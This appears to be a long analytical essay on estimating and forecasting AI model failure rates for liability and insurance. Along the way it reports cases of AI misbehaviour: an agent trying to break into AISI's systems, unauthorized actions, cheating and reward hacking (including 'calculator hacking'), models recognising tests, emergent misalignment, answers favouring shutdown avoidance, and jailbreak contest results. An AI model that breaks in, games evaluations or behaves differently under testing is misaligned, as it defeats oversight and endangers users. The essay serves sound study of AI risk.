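It is harder to defend letting models from before July 2025 serve as references without a full assessment. A long record of use may be some reassurance, but a model can qualify without the company showing that its record is good, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds for thinking its risks are unacceptable.

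The rule accounts for tools better than for other agents. Companies have to compare single versions of a model, and changing the tools makes it a different version. The Code's list of risk sources includes interactions with other AI systems, but none of the conditions specifically mentions them. A company could compare two models by running one agent at a time and miss the spread of cheating that Vaid found.

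The scenario condition can't help a company judge whether a failure was foreseeable, because applying it already requires that judgment. It also gives little protection against a successor that differs from its predecessors in a way nobody has imagined.

Companies have an incentive to define similarity broadly when they want an exemption and narrowly when another model causes an incident. The Code's definitions partly prevent this, because they count both safe reference models and the models exempted by comparison with them as "similar models". A company that uses an old model's safety to justify exempting a new one therefore has to treat an incident with either as evidence about the other.

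### Where earlier cases come from

Developers are the main source of information about their own models, and they usually publish a system card with safety test results for each major release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section on how the company uses the model internally, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one on monitoring after launch. The developer chooses most of the tests and decides which results to publish, so a model may have failure modes that the developer didn't report.

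Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August 2026 that a UK evaluation had found agents from both companies taking unauthorized actions online.

Near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, are another source of cases. AISI gives an example from a hacking test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. An estimate of how often agents try to break in should count this case just as it would a successful attack.

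Incident databases collect cases from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted the reports into categories, including 622 of destructive actions and 237 of unauthorized access. It rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible.

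### Failures without a denominator

The database of public posts doesn't record exposure, the number of runs or uses in which a failure could have happened. Its 237 reports of unauthorized access would imply a rate of about 1 in 42,000 if they came from 10 million runs, but about 1 in 42 million if they came from 10 billion. Both rates would be too low if most victims never posted about what happened.

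The database shows what share of reports involve each kind of failure, not how often agents fail that way. Unauthorized access makes up 6.6 percent of the reports, for example, but this doesn't mean that an agent has a 6.6 percent chance of gaining unauthorized access. A rise in the number of reports may mean that agents are getting worse, that more people are using them, or that more people are posting about them. A popular model can also collect more reports than a dangerous one that few people use.

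The company that runs a model can usually count its uses, but it may not have to disclose the number after an incident. The Code lists nine kinds of information for a serious incident report, including the harm, the chain of events, the cause and any related pattern of near misses, but not the number of uses. Adding it would take a developer little effort and would let the AI Office calculate an incident rate.

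Incident reports can show that a failure is possible and roughly how it happens. In court, they may also help prove that a developer knew or should have known of the danger, if the earlier incident passes a test of "substantial similarity". Without exposure counts, they can't show whether the failure happens in 1 run out of 1,000 or 1 out of 1 billion.

Contests and controlled tests do record the total number of attempts, so they can be used to calculate failure rates. In a 2025 contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave, and about 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. In the November 2026 contest, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts (2.8 percent) succeeded. The contests used different models, so the lower rate doesn't prove that safeguards improved.

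The result also depends on whether success is measured per attempt or per person. In the November contest, 2.8 percent of attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 people, or 26 percent, succeeded at least once. People made more than 1,200 attempts each on average, so nearly everyone would have succeeded if success had been equally likely on every attempt. A company worried about a few determined attackers should therefore not rely on the rate per attempt.

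An evaluator may know how many times a model was run but not how often it failed. Kouremetis reports that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3 percent of its records from a set of hacking tasks, and that another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis's own tests found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs before any instruction against it was added. The studies differed in their models and set-ups, and also in how they detected cheating. NIST cautions that its figures show what its review tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. Before comparing two models' records, an evaluator should check that the testers looked equally hard for failures.

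## Estimating a failure rate from few earlier cases

After choosing a reference class, an evaluator uses it to estimate the new model's failure rate. The class may contain only a dozen models, and the new model may have completed only a few test runs. Road and railway planners have a method that relies almost entirely on the class, while actuaries, who calculate insurance premiums, combine the class with the new case's own record.

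### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years.

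The team's first estimate was an inside view, based on the details of its own project. The expert's recollections provided an outside view, based on what had happened to similar projects. Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that neglecting such records is perhaps the main source of error in forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a procedure built on their work, called reference class forecasting:

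1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how the outcomes of those projects were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The UK's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. In a class of 172 road projects, 80 percent had exceeded their budgets by 32 percent or less. A planner who wants at most a 20 percent chance of overspending on a £100 million road should therefore budget £132 million. The method was first used in practice on a tram line in Edinburgh, whose promoters had budgeted about £320 million, including a 25 percent allowance for surprises. Consultants applied the figures for rail to the cost before that allowance and concluded that an 80 percent chance of staying within budget required £400 million.

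Flyvbjerg had strong evidence that ordinary forecasts of infrastructure costs were poor. On average, rail projects cost 45 percent more than forecast and roads 20 percent more, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. There was much less evidence that reference class forecasts of these costs did better, because planners had only just started making them.

The first step also leaves the evaluator with the choice Venn described, between using cases that closely resemble the one being judged and using a larger number of cases. The British scheme counted guided buses on wheels as roads, for which the budget increase was 32 percent, and guided buses on tracks as rail, for which it was 57 percent. A £100 million guided bus project could therefore need a budget of £132 million or £157 million. Statistical tests supported the categories, but such tests need many completed projects. For IT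 projects, the recommended increase ranged from 10 to 200 percent.

Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new. Sometimes earlier projects that were also the first of their kind can form a class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a Rand Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants, which cost more than twice their initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half were producing less than 75 percent of their planned output. An evaluator could similarly look at how earlier AI models behaved when they were the first to gain a new ability.

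Planners can use a smaller increase if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. Flyvbjerg doesn't give a formula for how much smaller it should be, but actuaries have one for a very similar problem.

### Credibility

Suppose an insurer covers a small delivery firm that has had no accidents in its first year. Charging nothing would be absurd, but charging the average for all delivery firms would ignore what little the insurer knows about this one. Actuaries use a weighted average:

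estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. In 1967 the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published what became the standard formula for it:

Z = n / (n + k)

For an AI model, n is the number of runs it has completed, and k depends on how much the models in the class differ.

The formula comes from comparing two imperfect guesses at the model's true failure rate. The model's own record may be wrong because of luck. If v is the variance of a single run's result, averaged over the models in the class, the average squared error of a record of n runs is v/n. The class rate may be wrong because this model differs from the others. Its average squared error is a, the variance between the models' true rates. These two errors are unrelated, so the average squared error of the weighted estimate is

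Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × a.

This is smallest when Z = a / (a + v/n), which equals n / (n + v/a). So k is v/a, the average variance within a model divided by the variance between models.

Suppose earlier models fail in 2 percent of runs on average, and their true failure rates have a variance of 0.0002, so they typically differ from the average by about 1.4 percentage points. For a model with failure rate p, the variance of one run's result is p(1 − p). This variance averages 0.0194 across the earlier models. Dividing 0.0194 by 0.0002 gives k = 97. The table shows the estimates for three new models.

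| Test record | Own rate | Z | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 200 runs | 5% | 0.67 | 4.0% |
| No failures in 20 runs | 0% | 0.17 | 1.7% |
| No runs | None | 0 | 2.0% |

The class has the same effect as adding 97 imaginary runs with 1.94 failures to the model's record. For the first model, that makes 11.94 failures in 297 runs, or 4.0 percent. The second model has never failed, but its developer should still expect about 17 failures in the next 1,000 runs.

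The more the models in a class differ, the less we can infer from the class about a new one. The next table keeps the average failure rate at 2 percent and changes only the variance between models.

| Variance between models | k | Estimate after 10 failures in 200 runs | Estimate after none in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 979 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.0002 | 97 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.0008 | 24 | 4.7% | 1.1% |

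The AI models in a real reference class can vary far more than this. If an evaluator used the nine models in the earlier table of cheating rates from Gray Swan as the reference class, k would be about 2, and a new model's own record would get 91 percent of the weight after only 20 runs.

Nobody can observe the models' true failure rates, and luck makes the observed rates vary more than the true ones. Suppose each earlier model completed 200 runs, and their observed rates have a variance of 0.0003. Luck accounts for about 0.0001 of that (0.0194 divided by 200), leaving 0.0002 for real differences between the models. With only ten models in the class, the 0.0002 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so k is uncertain as well.

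Credibility makes the choice of class matter less, but the choice still matters. For the new agent described earlier, the class rate could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 200. Suppose k is 200 for both classes, and the agent completes 200 runs. If it breaks into a computer once, the two estimates are about 1 in 390 and 1 in 200, which might support the same decision. If it never breaks in, they are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 400, which still differ by a factor of fifty. A much longer record without a break-in would start to count against the higher rate.

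When one class contains another, actuaries can apply the formula twice. They first weight a model family's record against the record of all models, then weight the new model's record against the result for its family.

### When insurers split a class

AIC, the score described earlier, can show whether splitting a class would improve predictions. Insurers have another reason to split classes, because customers respond to prices. Suppose half of an insurer's customers run careful agents and each cause $1,000 a year in claims, while the other half run careless agents and each cause $5,000. A premium of $3,000 covers the claims if everyone buys. But the careful firms would be paying three times the cost of their claims, and many would leave, a problem economists call adverse selection. If they all left, the insurer would have to raise the premium to $5,000.

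The insurer can prevent this by charging the two groups different premiums, if it can tell them apart. Asking is not enough, because careless firms can say they are careful. For this reason, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect adverse selection to be a serious problem in insuring AI agents. Two agents that give financial advice may look alike from outside even if only one has good filters and human oversight. The report recommends audits and regular tests, with lower premiums for firms that do well. Nuclear insurers already vary premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports.

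Splitting the reference class also changes the credibility calculation. Suppose half of the earlier models in the worked example had network access and failed in 3 percent of runs on average, while the others failed in 1 percent, and that this difference accounts for half of the variance in failure rates between models. The estimate for an untested model with network access then rises from 2 to 3 percent. For one with 10 failures in 200 runs, the estimate falls only from 4.0 to 3.8 percent. Choosing the right class therefore matters most for models that have had little testing.

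The law sometimes forbids insurers from using a split that the data support. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even where their claims differed. Many US states ban "unfairly discriminatory" rates. Under these bans, insurers can generally charge more for higher expected costs, but not on the basis of race. These rules protect people, so they don't stop an insurer from charging more for one AI model than for another. They could matter if the insurer based the premium for a hospital's AI agent on which patients the agent served. Even then, a ban on using a feature to set prices would not make the failures that the feature predicts less foreseeable.

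### How insurers treat AI failures

Most business insurance neither mentions AI nor excludes it, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies, which nobody had priced with agents in mind. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain if businesses bought separate cover. Other contributors come from insurers, universities and AI developers.

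Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording in the US, offers three exclusions for generative AI. The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for other kinds of liability policy. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, as quoted in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

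CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and reports that state regulators approved over 80 percent of such requests. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July 2026, someone who helped write the ISO exclusions didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that they were on thousands of policies by September.

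An exclusion puts very different risks into one class. Trout and colleagues note that ISO's definition covers both systems that only produce text or images and agents that take actions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

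An insurance exclusion for AI failures suggests that insurers took the possibility of losses seriously, and a plaintiff might cite it to show that such failures were foreseeable. But insurers often exclude a risk because they can't estimate its rate, so an exclusion is weak evidence that any particular failure was probable.

Insurers that cover AI base their prices on several different records. Cyber insurers mostly rely on conventional incidents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported that these insurers were generally clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. QBE's head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". In December 2026 the cyber insurer Coalition announced policy additions that explicitly cover some AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages*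 (2026).

Conventional cyber incidents are a reasonable reference class for an agent that breaks into a network. They are less suitable for an agent that does damage using access its owner gave it, because there may be no attacker and no break-in.

Another possible reference class is the record of past AI incidents. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which businesses that merely use AI hardly appear. An insurer could learn something from this record about the risk of a copyright claim against a developer, but very little about the pharmacy's deleted allergy records.

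Specialist insurers rely more on testing the system they insure. Munich Re agrees on a target with the customer, such as an error rate, and pays if the system does worse. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover and AIUC up to $50 million. These amounts are small compared with the largest claims. Even OpenAI has reportedly obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

Trout and colleagues propose a general pricing formula:

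premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Suppose agents destroy needed data with a stray password in 1 out of 50,000 runs, as in the pharmacy example, at an average cost of $20,000. A customer with 500,000 runs a year should expect ten such failures, costing $200,000. The insurer might multiply this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a medical setting, and 1.1 for the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. With a 10 percent profit margin, the premium comes to about $293,000. An error of a factor of two in the failure rate would make the premium wrong by the same factor.

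The formula lets the insurer use different reference classes for severity and probability. For severity, Trout and colleagues would look partly at similar mistakes by people, since a data breach costs much the same whether a person or an AI system causes it. For probability, they would use tests of the customer's own system until better claims records exist. In credibility terms, this gives nearly all the weight to the system's own record.

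Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* questions whether insurers can base prices on test scores. An error rate changes with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business setting. It also argues that the results aren't independent when the insurer runs the tests.

The credibility formula can allow for the gap between tests and real use. If b is the variance of that gap, the average squared error of the model's test record becomes v/n + b, and Z becomes a / (a + b + v/n). If b is 0.0001 in the worked example, the model with 10 failures in 200 test runs now gets a Z of 0.50 and an estimate of 3.5 percent. More testing would raise Z, but never above 0.67, because only records of real use can show how far real use differs from the tests.

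### Drift, shared causes and very large losses

Bühlmann's formula assumes that a model's failure rate stays the same across all the recorded runs, but developers often update models, and customers give them new tools and tasks. Suppose the model with 10 failures in 200 runs received an update halfway through, and failed 9 times before it and once after. The formula gives an estimate of 4.0 percent from all 200 runs and 1.5 percent from only the last 100. The lower estimate is better if the update fixed the problem, but it is based on half as much data.

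The class rate can also change over time. Using public data, AIUC estimated that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 350 percent a year. These estimates imply that incidents per unit of use fell about 80 percent over the two years. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, but if the decline is real, an insurer that used the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected about five times too many incidents.

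As in the AIC example, repeated runs of one task share causes, so they aren't independent evidence. If the 200 runs were 20 tasks run ten times each, and each task gave the same result every time, Z would fall from 0.67 to 0.17, and the estimate from 4.0 to 2.5 percent.

Shared causes are more dangerous for an insurer with many customers. Suppose it has 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. The expected total loss is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance that the total exceeds $20 million is less than 1 in 500. If every customer relies on the same model and all the losses occur together, there is a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion. The failure rate is the same in both cases, so the insurer could not detect the greater risk from the rate alone, even if it knew the rate exactly.

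Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses build on, and suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in those underlying models. Claims Journal reported that some cyber insurers are discussing similar exclusions. Such exclusions would be hard to apply, because without detailed logs an insurer often can't tell whether the underlying model or the customer's set-up caused a failure.

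Very large losses create a different problem, even when failures are independent, because a few cases determine the average. CSIS lists AI-related losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline chatbot's false statement about refunds, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. If 99 claims cost $10,000 each and one costs $100 million, the average is about $1 million, but it drops to $10,000 if the largest claim is left out.

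Credibility can still help estimate how often a model fails in such a class, because each failure counts once, however much it costs. It works badly for estimating the average cost of a failure. Costs vary so much within each model's record that the record gets almost no weight, and the class average may itself depend on one disaster. Trout and colleagues suggest red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, to find out how much damage it could do. Testers could check, for example, whether the pharmacy's agent can reach the only copy of the allergy records.

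## Forecasting failures that no earlier model has shown

Credibility weights pull the estimate for a model toward the observed rate in its class, but if nobody has seen the failure in that class, the observed rate is zero too. A forecaster can still work out how common the failure could be and still have gone unseen, and look for early signs of it in the new model or a reason to expect it.

### A thousand runs without a failure

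Suppose a new agent completes 1,000 test runs without deleting a file it should have kept. If it deletes such files in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5 percent when p is 0.3 percent, and smaller when p is higher, so statisticians call 0.3 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. At that rate, a million uses would produce 3,000 failures.

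The general version is the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n runs without a failure. To show that a failure is rarer than 1 in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million runs without one. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

Readers can easily forget the bound when they look at a table of results. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of openly available models by severity and scaled the counts up to a million queries. For the most severe errors, its table lists 250 per million for one Mistral model and 0 for another. Each model had answered only about 4,000 of the graded queries, so the 250 comes from a single error. The model with a zero could still make as many as 750 such errors per million queries.

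The rule also works if the cases are models instead of runs, but then it gives much weaker assurance. If none of twelve earlier models had a certain tendency, up to 22 percent of models like them could still have it. (For such small numbers the exact calculation gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n.)

All of this assumes that test runs resemble real use, an assumption that can fail if the model recognizes tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as coming from tests or from real users. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave better when it detects a test, and then no number of test runs without a failure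 would put an upper limit on its failure rate in real use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The rule of three treats all clean runs alike, although a model may have come much closer to failing in some than in others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these near failures to make forecasts. Models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a dangerous answer tomorrow. The chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior is its elicitation probability, which can be above zero even if the behavior has never occurred. The method has five steps:

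1. Collect a set of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in real use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n will exceed, for a much larger n, and convert that score back to a probability.

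The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 test queries. The tenth riskiest query has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. For simplicity, the line runs through just these two points.

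| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of a dangerous answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

The number of zeros in the second column halves from 8 to 4 between the two measured rows. If the trend follows a straight line, the number halves again with each tenfold increase in queries. The model would probably have refused all 1,000 test queries, but the forecast is that the worst query in a million would get a dangerous answer about a third of the time.

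Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities this way: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one reply. The last can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of a million queries has a 1 in a million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent.

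### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether four Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. To save compute, they mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from the tested model's word probabilities without generating replies.

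The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Its average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line forecast. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer to release than it is.

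The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of choosing that answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. Choosing an answer on a quiz is weak evidence about what an agent would do.

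Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when real users ask kinds of questions that the testers didn't. Even when both ask the same kinds, a test sample can miss a rare one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 1 in 300 prompts contained text optimized to make it reveal the password. A test sample of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891, representing real use, usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the optimized ones.

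This also happened with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

Fitting a line to a few extreme values is also risky. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) compared a model's most toxic replies before and after a small disturbance to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the disturbance seemed to make extreme replies much more common, and the fit passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of 30. After Zhou corrected a flaw in how the toxicity scores were scaled, the extreme values roughly followed the Gumbel pattern, which mildly supports the assumption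 behind the straight line.

Other researchers have found ways to make these measurements with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful reply in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. This let them estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also found that innocent changes to a question's wording could change the risk of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to test many phrasings. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so a court's expert or an insurer usually couldn't use it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need this access and uses it to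 estimate how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

These methods replace a class of earlier models with a class of queries to the new model itself, which is useful when the new model is unlike its predecessors. They can forecast failures too rare to show up in testing, but only those someone has already thought of, because an evaluator has to name a behavior before measuring its probability.

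### Trends from one model to the next

Forecasters can also extend trends in how a behavior has changed across earlier models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These relationships became known as scaling laws. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's average error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

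A model's skill at predicting text doesn't show which particular tasks it can do, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. A model that gets a long sum almost right scores zero if only a perfect answer counts. With partial credit, the improvement often looked gradual.

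Both sides have a point. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will succeed in about 1 attack out of 1,250. At 90 percent it will succeed in 12 percent of attacks, and at 99 percent in 82 percent. Measuring the individual steps would have shown steady progress, but the harm to a victim depends on whether the whole attack succeeds.

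In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling, a way to find trends without training a series of models. They took test results for dozens of public models and summarized each model's general ability in a few numbers. As general ability increased, performance on several supposedly emergent tasks rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could fit using the weaker models.

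Such curves are now a reasonable tool for forecasting skills if the test gives partial credit and the weaker models already score above zero. They are much less useful for propensities such as cheating, for which AISI found no clear trend as models became more capable. Even for skills, a trend can reverse. On one task in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, earlier models had got worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did well.

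For propensities, the simplest forecast is that a new model will behave like the one before it. Williams and colleagues tested this forecast against a more elaborate one, for which they took real conversations with an older model, deleted its last reply, and had the new model write that reply instead. They counted how often the new replies showed any of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about the use of a tool.

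For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than the older model's record in 11 of the 20 categories but was no more accurate overall, largely because many rates had hardly changed. Rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation did better in 8 of those. A predecessor's record is therefore a good guide when rates have changed little, but a developer doesn't know before release how much they have changed.

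The simulation can also reveal new failures, because a reviewer can read the replies without knowing what to look for. GPT-5.1 introduced one that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They found in hindsight that the simulation would have revealed it before release. But the simulation later underestimated the rate for GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2, mainly because the simulated set-up didn't match the real one closely enough. A simulation of a million conversations would also probably miss a disaster that happens in 1 out of 10 million.

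Outside evaluators don't have a developer's private conversations, but they can make rougher forecasts with WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI data. This gives them some way to check a developer's claim that a problem was unforeseeable, at least for chatbots.

### A predecessor that never succeeded

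AISI's tests of hacking skill show how badly a predecessor's record can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the institute's hardest test network, which simulates a well-protected company. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had taken over the network in every run it completed. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network, the model's safeguards were off, and a set-up error had given the model some extra access. But nobody had deliberately left a way in, and the model had no human help.

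A forecaster who used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference class would have had a record with no successes. The rule of three would have given an upper limit on GPT-5.6 Sol's own success rate, but not on its successor's. However many times GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, the record could not rule out that its successor would succeed every time.

Other evidence would have given some warning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. This is a large improvement, but much less abrupt than going from never to always. If taking over a network requires many steps in a row, as in the 20-step attack example, both results could reflect the same increase in skill.

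A broader reference class, the strongest models from all developers, would also have been more informative. In May 2026, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, and that AISI thought the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Anyone following this broader class could see that models were starting to complete tests that earlier ones had failed.

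OpenAI foresaw GPT-6 Astra's jump in hacking skill, and the best evidence came from testing that model rather than from its older model's record. OpenAI had rated the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for hacking skill, one level below "Critical", the rating for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI said the model's early results were too strong to rule out "Critical".

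GPT-6 Astra is much more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may also try to break in less often. OpenAI says in its safety overview of Astra that the model is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. If so, Sol's overall rate of break-ins would be a poor guide to Astra's.

### Failures that people predicted from theory

Some failures were foreseeable before any machine had shown them, because people understood what would cause them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine would pursue the purpose people had given it, even where this differed from what they wanted. This happens because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including any the system finds that scores well without doing the job.

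More than fifty years later, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. Models that hack a chess game or cheat on a test do much the same thing.

The theory predicts the kind of failure, but not its form or how often it will occur. Nobody seems to have expected calculator hacking in particular, although Williams and colleagues classify it as reward hacking, which everyone in the field expected. Cheating rates varied enormously in Gray Swan's tests, even though all the developers knew about the problem.

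A more exact theory can at least identify what to measure. Developers often train a model to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate each reply. To keep the trained model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior. Zhou describes a 2024 proof by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that this precaution can fail. If the reward model sometimes overrates replies enormously, and such errors aren't rare enough, the trained model can reach unlimited predicted ratings with almost no penalty. They also examined two reward models and found that neither had errors of this kind. An evaluator could run the same check on a new reward model before any failure occurs.

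### A result that surprised researchers

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a finding they call emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived people. Models trained in the same way on secure code did not do this, and neither did models whose training examples included a user asking for insecure code for a computer security class.

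The researchers had not set out to test for this. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that quotes them at length, explains that they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe its own learned behavior. When they asked the models to rate their alignment with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the researchers checked whether the scores were accurate.

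Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers who had not heard about the results. Respondents judged how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, which included the real results alongside plausible alternatives. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler.

The survey is a good way to find out what experts could foresee, because the respondents didn't know which outcomes were real and so couldn't adjust their answers to fit them. Once the results were public, many people online said they had expected them, but few could point to a prediction they had made.

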